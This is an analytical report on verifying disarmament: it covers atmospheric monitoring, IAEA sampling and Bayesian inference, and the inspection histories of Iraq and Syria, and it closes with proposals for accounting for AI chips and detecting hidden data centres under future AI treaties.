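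A more basic limitation is that the stations measure emissions, not stocks. Most of the CFC-11 in a new foam panel stays there for years. By 2019 the foam and other products in eastern China may have contained as much as 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before 2013, several times what the region emitted in any one year. That gas will leak out over decades, and scientists will have to subtract it from future readings to tell whether anyone has resumed production. If a company had stored CFC-11 in steel cylinders that didn't leak, the stations would have detected none of it.

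This is less of a problem with HFC-23. Factories that do not destroy it mostly vent it at once, so a change in their behaviour quickly affects how much enters the air.

### Why weapons rarely leave such a signal

Armies keep chemical weapons in sealed drums and shells, much like the gas in those cylinders. If sarin leaks, it breaks down within days or weeks, so it never accumulates in the global atmosphere. The quantities are also small. If all of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria declared had been as long-lived as CFC-11 and had escaped in a single year, they would have raised the atmospheric concentration by about 0.05 ppt. That release would be only about a quarter of the uncertainty in Montzka's 2018 estimate of the rise in CFC-11 emissions.

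Uranium particles from an enrichment plant settle nearby, where inspectors can collect them in swipe samples if the state lets them in. Bacteria grown for a weapon can die soon after release, and a missile in a shed emits nothing. Data centres draw power and give off heat, but the heat does not build up in the air for decades.

The nearest nuclear equivalent to CFC-11 is krypton-85, a radioactive gas that forms in reactor fuel and escapes during reprocessing. It reacts with almost nothing, mixes through the atmosphere and has a half-life of nearly 11 years, and very little of it is natural. Analysts have used it to estimate past plutonium production. But civil reprocessing plants have lawfully released so much that emissions from a small secret plant would be hard to distinguish from the background except at close range. Such emissions would be easier to detect if countries stopped civil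 reprocessing, much as new CFC-11 emissions became easier to notice after legal production ended.

A nuclear explosion produces radioactive xenon, which can seep out of the ground after an underground test. A Japanese station detected xenon 55 days after North Korea's test of February 2013. Monitoring xenon can help confirm that a state has tested a bomb, but it can't reveal an untested bomb kept in a bunker, because that bomb releases no xenon.

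## How much confidence a search gives, and when to close the case

A bomb in a bunker gives off nothing that a distant station can measure, so inspectors have to search for it, and they can seldom search everywhere. If they find nothing, that is more reassuring the more likely they were to find a bomb had one been there. Inspectors can calculate this detection probability for a store of declared containers, but they can only estimate it for a whole country.

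### How many containers, how many sites

The IAEA does not measure every container in a large store. It works out how many containers a state would have to empty to obtain one significant quantity, then checks enough of them at random to have a good chance of picking at least one that the state has emptied. The rule is approximately:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

Here n is the number of containers to check, N is the number in the store, and d is the number the state would have to empty. β is the probability the agency is willing to accept of missing every emptied container.

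Suppose a store holds 100 cylinders, each with 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A state would have to empty five of them to obtain 25 kg, so d is 5. If the agency wants a detection probability of 90 per cent, β is 0.1:

n = 100 × (1 − 0.1^(1/5)) = 100 × (1 − 0.63) ≈ 37

If each cylinder held 25 kg, the state would need to empty only one, and inspectors would have to check 90 of the 100 for the same assurance.

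A careful state would take a little from many cylinders rather than empty a few. Taking 250 grams from each of the 100 would also yield 25 kg, and every cylinder would still contain enriched uranium and be only 5 per cent short. Inspectors therefore combine quick checks on many containers, which catch missing or dummy material, with precise measurements on a few, which catch small removals.

The same reasoning applies to a list of suspected sites. If inspectors visit 20 of 100 sites at random and one of the 100 holds a cache, they have a 20 per cent chance of finding it. If five sites hold caches, the chance of finding at least one is:

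1 − (80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96) ≈ 0.68

| Caches among 100 sites | 20 sites visited | 50 sites visited | 90 sites visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 36% | 75% | 99% |
| 5 | 68% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Random visits are therefore fairly good at exposing a programme that has scattered its weapons but poor at finding a single store. They are also much better at proving a declaration false than at finding everything it omits. With five caches and 20 visits, inspectors find one cache on average and have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding all five.

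### What the calculation leaves out

The figures in the table hold only if inspectors always recognise a cache when they visit the right site. If they miss the cache on one such visit in five, because the shells are behind a false wall or under a floor, the chance of finding a single cache in 20 visits falls from 20 to 16 per cent. The chance of finding at least one of five caches falls from 68 to about 59 per cent.

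The weapons may also be at a site that is missing from the list because nobody has ever suspected it. If there is a 30 per cent chance of that, inspectors who visit all 100 listed sites and overlook nothing have only a 70 per cent chance of finding the weapons. Inspectors knew the depot that held Libya's mustard shells, but it might not have appeared on a list of places to search for undeclared weapons.

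In practice inspectors choose sites using leads rather than at random. Those who found Syria's undeclared bombs in May 2026 had gone to locations the OPCW called "high-priority". Good leads can raise the detection probability far above the figures in the table. If informants and old documents make it 60 per cent likely that a cache is at one of 20 particular sites, visiting those sites gives a 60 per cent chance of finding it instead of 20 per cent.

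Inspectors who start with their best leads can't use the results to estimate what remains. In Syria, at least four of the first 20 or so locations inspected looked as if the government should have declared them. If those had been a random sample, inspectors could expect around 16 more among the next 80. The true number is probably lower, because the remaining leads are presumably weaker. A government that can guess the inspectors' priorities can also move its weapons to the places at the bottom of the list, so some random visits are worthwhile even when there are good leads.

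### Why the same search persuades some and not others

A detection probability is the chance of finding something if it is there. Governments want to know the reverse, which is how likely it is that something is there after inspectors have found nothing. Bayes' rule connects the two, but it also needs a prior, the probability that someone gave to hidden weapons before the search:

probability after = prior × (1 − D) ÷ [prior × (1 − D) + (1 − prior)]

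D is the detection probability. The formula assumes that inspectors never report a find in a country that has nothing. With a D of 80 per cent and a prior of 50 per cent:

0.5 × 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 0.1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 17 per cent

A government that was 90 per cent sure beforehand gets a very different answer from the same search:

0.9 × 0.2 ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 64 per cent

| Belief before | After one empty search | After two | After three |
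|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 17% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 64% | 26% | 7% |

Both governments have reasoned correctly. More searching would eventually lead them to agree, but only if each search could find what the others missed. A second team that works from the same list and asks the same witnesses will probably miss the same things as the first, so few people should change their minds if it finds nothing.

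Suspicious governments also tend to have less faith in the search's ability to find hidden weapons. A government that was 90 per cent sure beforehand that weapons were hidden, and believes inspectors had only a 30 per cent chance of finding any, will still be 86 per cent sure after a search that finds nothing. No experiment can establish the detection probability for a whole country, so governments that disagree about it cannot easily prove each other wrong.

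In *Disarming Iraq?*, a study of UNSCOM based partly on interviews with former inspectors, Braut-Hegghammer (2004) argues that unresolved questions are unsurprising in any nationwide accounting effort. Several governments nevertheless saw the unresolved questions about Iraq as evidence that it meant to keep weapons, because it had demonstrably tried to do so before.

Bayes' rule also applies to obstruction. Suppose a state with hidden weapons would block inspectors 90 per cent of the time, and a disarmed state with other secrets, such as its leader's movements, would block them 60 per cent of the time. If the initial probability of hidden weapons is 50 per cent, a blocked inspection raises it only to 60 per cent. If a disarmed state would block inspectors just 10 per cent of the time, the probability rises to 90 per cent. Much of the argument about Iraq's behaviour was about whether Iraq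 would have had other reasons to block inspectors if it had disarmed.

Two governments that agree on the probability of hidden weapons may still disagree about whether to stop searching. If one thinks that missing a cache would be ten times as bad as continuing to suspect an innocent state, it should close the case only when the probability is below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. In the table, a government that starts at 50 per cent reaches that point after two searches, and one that starts at 90 per cent needs three. If missing a cache is only twice as bad, the threshold is 33 per cent, and the government that started at 50 per cent can stop after the first search.

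### One per cent of a large stock

Weighing and sampling have limits too, and these become more serious as the stock grows. If inspectors measure 1,000 kg of uranium-235 with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, or 10 kg, the measurement will be wrong by more than 10 kg about a third of the time, even if nobody has taken anything.

Inspectors have to decide how large a shortage should raise the alarm. If they accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest cases, they have to ignore any shortage below about 16 kg. They would notice the loss of a full significant quantity, 25 kg, about 80 per cent of the time. A loss would have to be about 33 kg for them to be 95 per cent sure of noticing it. A significant quantity of plutonium is only 8 kg, and if inspectors measured 1,000 kg of plutonium equally well, they would notice a loss of that size about 20 per cent of the time.

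With 10,000 kg of uranium-235 and the same percentage error, one standard deviation is 100 kg. The chance of noticing that 25 kg is missing falls to 8 per cent, barely more than the 5 per cent chance of an alarm when nothing is missing.

Measuring more containers reduces the effect of some errors but not others. Suppose the 1,000 kg is in 100 cylinders of 10 kg and each weighing is off by about 0.1 kg, sometimes high and sometimes low. The errors partly cancel, and the total is off by only about 1 kg. But if the scale reads 1 per cent high, all 100 weighings are too high and the total is off by the full 10 kg. Inspectors can reduce this kind of error by using several instruments and checking them against known standards. They can do this only while the material still exists.

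Seals and cameras avoid much of the problem. If inspectors have measured a cylinder once and its seal is intact, they don't need to weigh it again to know that nobody has opened it. The original measurement still has a 1 per cent error, but that error cannot hide a later theft. When inspectors arrive after more than a decade of unmonitored production, as in South Africa, they have no seals to check, and the error applies to the plant's entire production history.

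### What inspectors wrote when they stopped

The IAEA's 1993 "no indication" finding on South Africa described the result of a search and was not a guarantee that there was nothing to find. The agency also applied a lower, practical standard of proof to what was left of the programme. According to the IAEA report, its team considered a bomb component destroyed if nobody could rebuild it faster or more cheaply than designing or making a new one. The team applied almost the same test to the shafts at the Kalahari test site, where restoring them only had to be harder or more expensive than digging new ones.

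This test makes sense for equipment, because a state gains nothing by keeping a wreck that costs more to repair than to replace. It works less well for enriched uranium, which is expensive to make and lasts for hundreds of millions of years. For uranium, the agency relied on its material balance and on continued access. It planned to use South Africa's standing invitation to return to any place connected with the old programme, and to request access to other places case by case. A later discovery could therefore have reopened the agency's conclusion.

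The IAEA reached a similar conclusion on Iraq's nuclear programme, although Iraq had been far less cooperative. In reports to the Security Council in 1997 and 1998, it described a technically coherent picture of the programme and found no sign that Iraq could still make useful amounts of material for bombs, though questions remained about foreign help and missing design documents. It said that any search of a whole country for easily concealed items leaves some doubt, and that how much doubt to accept was a matter of policy.

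When inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, the IAEA had to check whether Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme during the four years without them. In early 2003 it reported several times that it had found no evidence of this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Unfinished Business in Iraq*. It still wanted full technical descriptions of Iraq's past work, all related documents and the names of everyone involved, but it did not treat the missing information as a reason to doubt that the programme was over.

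UNMOVIC, which dealt with Iraq's other weapons, drew up a list of "key remaining disarmament tasks", as the Security Council had told it to do in 1999. It submitted its programme of work on these tasks on 19 March 2003. The inspectors had left Iraq the day before, and the invasion began that day. The Arms Control Association counts a dozen unresolved issues in the list and summarises UNMOVIC's judgement on most of them:

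| Issue | What was missing or in doubt | UNMOVIC's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Scud missiles | 2 of 819 | Iraq may have kept some |
| Nerve agent VX | production records; key ingredients | Iraq may have kept some capability |
| Sarin and a related agent | about 40 tonnes in munitions | unlikely to be usable still |
| Mustard agent | 550 shells and about 450 bombs | usable ones may remain |
| Chemical warhead for a short-range rocket | documents dated after the declared end of the work | no evidence of work after 1990, but possible |
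| Anthrax | destruction of the bulk agent | about 10,000 litres presumed to remain |

For several unresolved issues, UNMOVIC wrote that a possibility "cannot be excluded", whereas the IAEA reported "no indication". An inspector who had searched a warehouse and found nothing could truthfully write either, but the two phrases would give readers different impressions. The difference in wording partly reflected a difference in the evidence, since a uranium enrichment programme needs large plants while producing anthrax needs only a few tanks. UNMOVIC had also been instructed to list what was unresolved.

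UNMOVIC's entry on anthrax stated a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres had survived, rather than just a possibility. Iraq had declared 8,445 litres, but UNSCOM had calculated that Iraq's equipment could have produced 22,000 to 39,000 litres and that the missing growth media would have been enough for 15,000 to 25,000. UNMOVIC relied on these calculations and also rejected Iraq's claim that it had stopped production in 1990. But the calculations showed only how much Iraq could have made, and there was no direct evidence that the anthrax still existed. The Iraq Survey Group later judged that Iraq had probably destroyed it.

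Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, was more careful when he addressed the Security Council on 14 February 2003. The Iraqi air force document on chemical bombs suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. Blix warned against jumping to the conclusion that the agent existed, but said that it might. By then, many governments were using "unaccounted for" as if it meant "hidden". Of the 15,000 empty rockets that Iraq claimed to have melted, UNMOVIC had found 14, and Iraq had handed over four more.

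### What the Security Council asked for

Any permanent member of the Council could veto a decision to end the ban on Iraqi exports, so in practice Iraq had to satisfy the most suspicious of them. For imports, resolution 687 also required the Council to consider the Iraqi government's "policies and practices", which could cover almost anything.

The condition became less clear over time. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq met its obligations on weapons. If the United States would veto the lifting of sanctions whatever the inspectors found, Iraq had less reason to help them. Braut-Hegghammer argues that the Council's disagreement over when sanctions could end weakened the whole inspection system and eventually discouraged Iraq from cooperating.

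In resolution 1284 of December 1999, the Council offered Iraq a smaller reward that it could get sooner, a suspension of the sanctions. The Council intended to suspend them if Iraq cooperated fully for 120 days after a new monitoring system was in operation and made progress on the key remaining tasks. The suspension would last for 120 days at a time and end if Iraq stopped cooperating. The Council also required UNMOVIC to define precisely what Iraq had to do for each task, which addressed the old complaint that every answer led to another question.

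It was a better design than the first, because Iraq could gain something without anyone first having to prove a negative. But it came too late to be tested. China, France and Russia abstained, and Iraq refused to admit inspectors for almost three more years.

### Syria's voting rights

The OPCW began with a strict condition for Syria too, and later relaxed it. In April 2021 its members voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Syria kept its membership and all its obligations, but could no longer vote, stand for election to the Executive Council or hold office in the organisation's main bodies. The OPCW had never done this to a member before, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

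By late May 2026 Syria had completed none of the measures that the Executive Council had demanded in July 2020, which the members had made the condition for restoring these rights. But OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which the members adopted in November 2025, had already allowed the Council to act on "any progress made" instead, while stating that this sets no precedent.

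Syria amended its declaration on 15 June 2026. On 29 June, 19 of the 26 issues were still open. On 9 July the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, in a decision that Qatar proposed and 66 other states sponsored. Abdulghany emphasises in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that the Council did not accept the declaration as complete or end anybody's criminal responsibility for the attacks. Syria still has to do everything the Council demanded in 2020.

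The OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances" since Assad's fall, DW reported. In its October 2025 decision on destroying weapons where searchers find them, the Council had already contrasted the new situation with "more than 11 years of obstruction" (OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025)). Wider diplomacy probably also helped. The day before the vote, the United States announced it would remove Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

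The change of government is a good reason to believe that Syria's leaders are not hiding Assad's weapons, but they may not know where to look for them, so the change does little to show that none are left. The Council seems to have understood this. On the day of the decision, it undertook to keep monitoring Syria's progress and to take whatever decisions were needed to eliminate the remaining weapons, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. Four months later, inspectors identified what was probably more equipment from the programme, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

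Restoring the rights was a reasonable decision, mainly because it did so little to weaken the inspectors. Their powers come from the convention and the decisions of 2013, which remain in force. Having a vote in the OPCW does not help anyone hide a shell, and the members could suspend the rights again. But the decision made the condition they had set in 2021 less credible. A future government under suspension will remember that the OPCW once waived a requirement to resolve every issue, regardless of the decision's wording on precedents.

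### Who has to prove it

UNSCOM's argument for placing the burden of proof on Iraq applies to other states too. A state can keep its records, invite inspectors to watch the destruction and order its officials to talk, all of which takes far less effort than searching a country. If inspectors had to prove that weapons existed, a state could burn its archive and wait. Resolution 687, as Braut-Hegghammer describes it, obliged Iraq to disarm in a way that UNSCOM could confirm. On that reading, Iraq violated the resolution in 1991 by destroying its weapons secretly, even though it did destroy most of them.

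But a state that has destroyed the evidence can't undo the breach, and punishing it indefinitely gives it no reason to cooperate on anything else. Syria's present government is in an even worse position because it didn't destroy the evidence itself. Its foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, told reporters in October 2026 that Assad's government had hidden or destroyed records, according to Arab News.

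A state can't produce evidence that no longer exists, but it can always open sites, hand over the papers it has, release officials from secrecy and explain how the gaps arose. A state that refuses any of this deserves suspicion. If it does all of it, inspectors should say in advance which further evidence would settle each question, and what they will conclude if that evidence no longer exists. Another government that still claims the state has hidden weapons should then have to give inspectors something they can test, such as a place, a supplier or a witness. This approach would not protect against a perfectly hidden cache, but twelve years of demanding proof from Iraq didn't provide that protection either.

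### Rewards before full proof

Some governments want to withhold rewards until the end because they fear losing their leverage. Once sanctions are lifted, other countries will resist reimposing them because they have contracts to protect. A state that has received what it wanted may lose interest in answering the last few questions, and officials who know about a hidden store have less reason to come forward.

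The opposing argument is that a reward for closing the case motivates a state only if it believes the case will close. Iraq stopped cooperating with disarmament inspections in August 1998, when it had little hope that the export ban would be lifted. Syria's new government began opening sites and letting inspectors interview former staff in 2025, before the OPCW's members had signalled that they might restore its rights. The 37 boxes of documents followed in early 2026, after that signal, but it is hard to tell how much the prospect of regaining those rights mattered, because the government had many other reasons to seek good relations.

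Staged rewards seem best when each one can be withdrawn and is tied to something inspectors have verified. Arab News reported that Al-Shaibani and Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's head, discussed a joint plan for Syria with "measurable milestones". Suitable milestones might be visiting all the priority sites or analysing all the documents. A fixed number of weapons found would be a bad milestone, because it would reward a government for discovering caches if they exist but be impossible to meet if they don't.

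### Watching the future instead of explaining the past

After UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, the permanent members of the Security Council disagreed about what should replace it. China, France and Russia wanted a body that would concentrate on making sure, through monitoring, that Iraq did not build new weapons. The United States and Britain wanted it to resolve the old questions as well. Braut-Hegghammer explains that part of the disagreement was whether inspectors could tell that Iraq stayed disarmed without first establishing that it had disarmed.

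Most of a weapons programme's long-term danger lies in its ability to produce more weapons. Monitoring with cameras, sensors and regular visits can detect production without anyone having to reconstruct what happened ten years earlier. Old weapons may also degrade. UNMOVIC thought it unlikely that Iraq's old sarin or any remaining botulinum toxin would still be potent. Missing sarin from 1990 therefore matters little if inspectors are confident that the state cannot make more.

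This reasoning fails for weapons and materials that last. Iraq's mustard agent was still nearly pure after seven years in its shells, and highly enriched uranium does not spoil. A camera in a factory cannot detect an old bomb in a bunker elsewhere. Monitors also need a starting list of equipment, and if a state leaves ten fermenters off it, nobody will watch them. Answers about the past are useful partly because they tell inspectors what to monitor.

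A full account of the past does not remove the need for monitoring either. UNSCOM measured disarmament mainly by counting weapons and the equipment that Iraq had made or imported for them. It could not destroy what Iraq's scientists knew or remove every machine that a civilian factory might also need. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that even "complete" disarmament in this sense would have been reversible. She also thinks monitoring could deter Iraq from rebuilding only while the Council appeared committed to complete disarmament.

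How far monitoring can replace an explanation depends on the weapon. It can largely replace one for a short-lived agent that needs a large plant, but it is of very little use for a stock of enriched uranium, because a state could leave the uranium untouched for decades without producing more.

### How well verification has worked

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is one of the few reviews of verification across several treaties. It examines the strongest verification system that states had widely put into practice for each of three kinds of nuclear agreement. For treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, this was IAEA inspections under the Additional Protocol. For American treaties with the Soviet Union and Russia that limited both sides' arsenals, it was the on-site inspections of the later treaties. For bans on nuclear tests, it was the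 worldwide network of sensors used to detect them.

Baker found no known major failure in any of the three systems. There were at most a few known attempts at serious violations, such as developing a banned type of missile, and the systems detected them all. Weaker, earlier systems did worse. The IAEA's older inspections concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. According to Baker, other people discovered these undeclared programmes, or the states abandoned them, before they produced a bomb.

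This is encouraging but less conclusive than it sounds. Nobody can count undetected violations, and Baker relied mainly on reports by the IAEA and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group. The number of cases is also very small. Even if inspectors detected three attempts out of three, the system could still be mediocre, because one that detects only 37 per cent of violations would detect all three about one time in 20. A system that detects 74 per cent would detect ten out of ten about as often.

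States also choose whether to join stronger verification systems such as the Additional Protocol, which Iran stopped applying. The states that accept the protocol may be those with the least to hide, so its record could be clean even if it were bad at detecting violations. But if a state stays out because it fears exposure, that is some evidence that the protocol works.

Baker's review does not cover chemical and biological weapons, where the record is worse. OPCW inspectors missed Libya's filled shells until a new government pointed them out, and Syria used sarin after inspectors had verified the removal of its declared chemicals. UNSCOM took four years to establish that Iraq had made biological weapons, even with the most intrusive mandate inspectors had ever had. Most governments took even longer to believe that Iraq's weapons were gone. By 2004, however, many analysts thought that the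 inspections in Iraq had achieved more than American and British officials had claimed before the war.

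## Accounting for AI chips and finding hidden data centres

In recent years, researchers have asked whether methods like those used for weapons could check that a promise to limit AI is being kept. Most of their proposals start with the chips.

A state or company could give up the specialised chips that train and run large AI models, and the data centres that house them. It could delete a particular model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. Or it could promise to give up an ability, such as automated hacking, which would mean being unable to soon build another model with the same skill.

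In AI, chips are the closest match to fissile material. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and training a leading model takes thousands of them for weeks or months. Inspectors would have more trouble tracking a model's weights, which anyone with access can copy, or the engineering knowledge that its abilities partly depend on. But chips, unlike uranium, have many ordinary uses. The same chip can rank videos one day and train a banned model the next, so inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

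No publicly known international agreement in force at the end of 2026 requires a state to declare its AI chips or let inspectors count them. American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but they are US law and don't require China to declare the chips it has. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposed checks, some from draft agreements and others from studies of verification methods. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip.

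### A balance for chips

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, write that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the companies that own them. Both figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power used for AI.

The "chips" that Koopmanschap and Barten count are almost certainly units of computing power, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google has the computing power of about 5 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip, or roughly 25 per cent of the world total. That would imply a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, which matches the 1.12 million "chips" that Koopmanschap and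 Barten list for China.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second by the figure for an H100. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the 416,458 older TPU v5e chips Google acquired in early 2024 were equivalent to only 82,702 H100s. A hall with a capacity of 10,000 H100-equivalents might therefore hold about 4,300 TPUv7s or 50,000 TPU v5es, so an inspector would have to identify the type of chip as well as count the chips to work out the hall's capacity.

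With the unit corrected, the balance at the end of 2025 looks like this:

| Entry | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sold or delivered | 20.2 million | mostly revenue divided by estimated prices |
| Retired or destroyed | not deducted | no estimate |
| Owned by named companies | 15.7 million | estimated shares of sales |
| Owned by Chinese customers | 1.12 million | sales of chips made for China |
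| Owned by others, some unknown | 3.36 million | whatever is left |
| In data centres that Epoch AI has identified | about 3 million | permits, company documents, satellite images |
| Counted by international inspectors | none | |

The three ownership figures add up to the total, apart from rounding. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would explain most of the last 4.5 million and leave "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". This is a judgement for which they give no calculation, and they treat the million chips as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

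That limit is weaker than it looks, because nobody has tracked individual chips to their owners. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, and checks the result against the companies' reported spending. If this method assigns a company two million H100-equivalents, the company could keep 100,000 of them in an undeclared building without changing any figure in the account. The balance by location is much less complete than the balance by owner, since about 17 million H100-equivalents are not at any identified site. Most of these are probably in ordinary commercial data centres that Epoch AI did not catalogue, because it covered only the largest and most visible ones.

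The opening figure is also incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only the largest chip designers, starts in 2022 at the earliest and leaves out the makers' unsold stock. It also does not subtract retired chips, on the reasonable grounds that sales have grown so fast that old chips hardly affect the total.

Retired chips could matter a great deal to a verifier, though. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 700,000 A100s, the H100's predecessor, in 2022. These chips make up only about 1 per cent of the world's computing power, but they are equivalent to 220,000 H100s. If a state said it had scrapped chips on that scale with nobody watching, inspectors would be in much the same position as UNSCOM was with Iraq's melted rockets.

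### What an error of one per cent could hide

One per cent of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about 200,000, enough for two clusters of 100,000. Colossus 1, a data centre in Tennessee, was the largest in the world when it reached 100,000 in September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

A cluster of that size is hard to power discreetly. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts. Servers, networking and cooling bring the site's total to about 140 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten use a lower figure of one kilowatt per chip, which gives 100 megawatts. At either figure, the site would use about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a site using them would need less power for the same amount of computing.

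The real error in the total is probably well above 1 per cent. Epoch AI tested its model against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025, not counting China. The model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. A Blackwell is worth about 2.5 H100s, so the model undercounted Blackwells by 1.15 million H100-equivalents and overcounted Hoppers by 300,000. The net discrepancy of about 850,000 is nearly as large as the remainder that Koopmanschap and Barten expect after further tracing.

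Chips are separate objects that a factory can number and count exactly, so this error differs from the measurement error that troubled the IAEA in South Africa. Epoch AI is in a position closer to Cochran's because it too has to work from outside. An agency with the manufacturers' shipping records could remove most of the error in the opening figure, as UNSCOM did when Russia supplied the number of Scuds delivered to Iraq. The agency would still have to find out where the chips went.

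### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90 per cent range 290,000 to 1.6 million). That was about 3 per cent of the world's stock and perhaps a third of China's.

The researchers reached this figure in two ways. First, they added up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. Second, they multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each probably sold, which gave about 700,000.

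The two results are close, but both depend heavily on guesses. For the first, the researchers assumed that investigators and journalists had noticed between 10 and 80 per cent of the smuggling, with a median of 25 per cent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion. Some cases also appear in both sets of evidence, so the results are not fully independent. The estimate is good evidence that smuggling is large, but it is a poor guide to the actual amount.

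Smuggled chips are included in the world total, because the manufacturer sold them to somebody, but they are recorded under the wrong owner or country. Checking only that sales match purchases would miss this, so a verifier would have to check in person whether the buyer still has the chips.

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows what such a check can find. Bloomberg, cited by Epoch AI, reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but that Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 were equivalent to roughly 111,000 H100s, more than Colossus 1 had in 2024. They may have gone to China, but some may have been in transit or in storage, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted. As with Iraq's mustard shells, inspectors can use the discrepancy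 to decide what to ask.

A single visit may not be enough either. One broker told reporters that his order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance maker was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the order among the alleged diversions.

### Following chips from the factory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that inspectors should track chips rather than rely on detecting secret data centres. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI. They write that secret data centres may be hard to detect and that many sites could work together as one, but that the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. The Taiwanese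 company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

Auditors could compare these companies' records. For example, a chip designer might report a million finished chips when its suppliers had delivered enough memory for 1.1 million. The designer would have to explain the extra memory, which might be faulty or still in a warehouse. UNSCOM similarly used Iraq's imports of growth media to expose its biological programme. Chip auditors would have the advantage that legitimate chip companies keep detailed accounts and have customers who check deliveries.

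At the data centre, inspectors would count the declared chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start doing this immediately, because it needs access but no new technology. It would give inspectors the continuity of knowledge that the IAEA had over Iran's uranium until June 2025, but they would lose it, as the IAEA did, if the state stopped cooperating.

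Chips could also report their own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area. A chip can delay its reply to seem farther away than it is, but it can't seem nearer. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to prove its identity, because anyone who extracted it could have another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before states could rely on this method against one another.

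Koopmanschap and Barten think factory tracking is technically sufficient for new chips at present, because so few plants can make them that governments could halt production if all else failed. They deliberately leave out legal, commercial and political obstacles, which are large. A halt would also stop the supply of chips for every legitimate use, and governments would be reluctant to order one over a modest discrepancy in the accounts.

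### Checking what the known chips are doing

Even if inspectors know where every chip in a data centre is, they still have to check that the operator is not using any of them for a prohibited purpose.

One method is compute accounting, a material balance of chip time. The operator logs every job, and inspectors check that the declared jobs account for all the available chip time. They can re-run samples of the declared work on a separate computer that both sides trust to see whether the results match. They can also compare the log with the site's power use.

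A small remainder can again be a large quantity. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can explain 95 per cent of them, 360,000 are left. An H100 that runs at about 40 per cent of its rated 16-bit speed performs some 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the unexplained time is enough for:

360,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 5 × 10^23 operations

That is half of what the strictest of the eight proposals would allow for an entire training run.

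A simpler approach is to make some chips unsuitable for large training runs. To train a model together, chips have to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips used to answer users' questions send out little more than text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, for example, 128 chips but only a slow connection to anything outside it. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and would not require inspectors to see the operator's code.

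Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, combine such checks into six "layers". Mauricio Baker, the lead author, also wrote the 2023 review of nuclear treaties. The layers are:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | the chip keeps a protected log of its activity | unsolved technical problems; suppliers may be untrustworthy |
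| Taps on the network | a device that both sides have vetted reads the data passing between chips | the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
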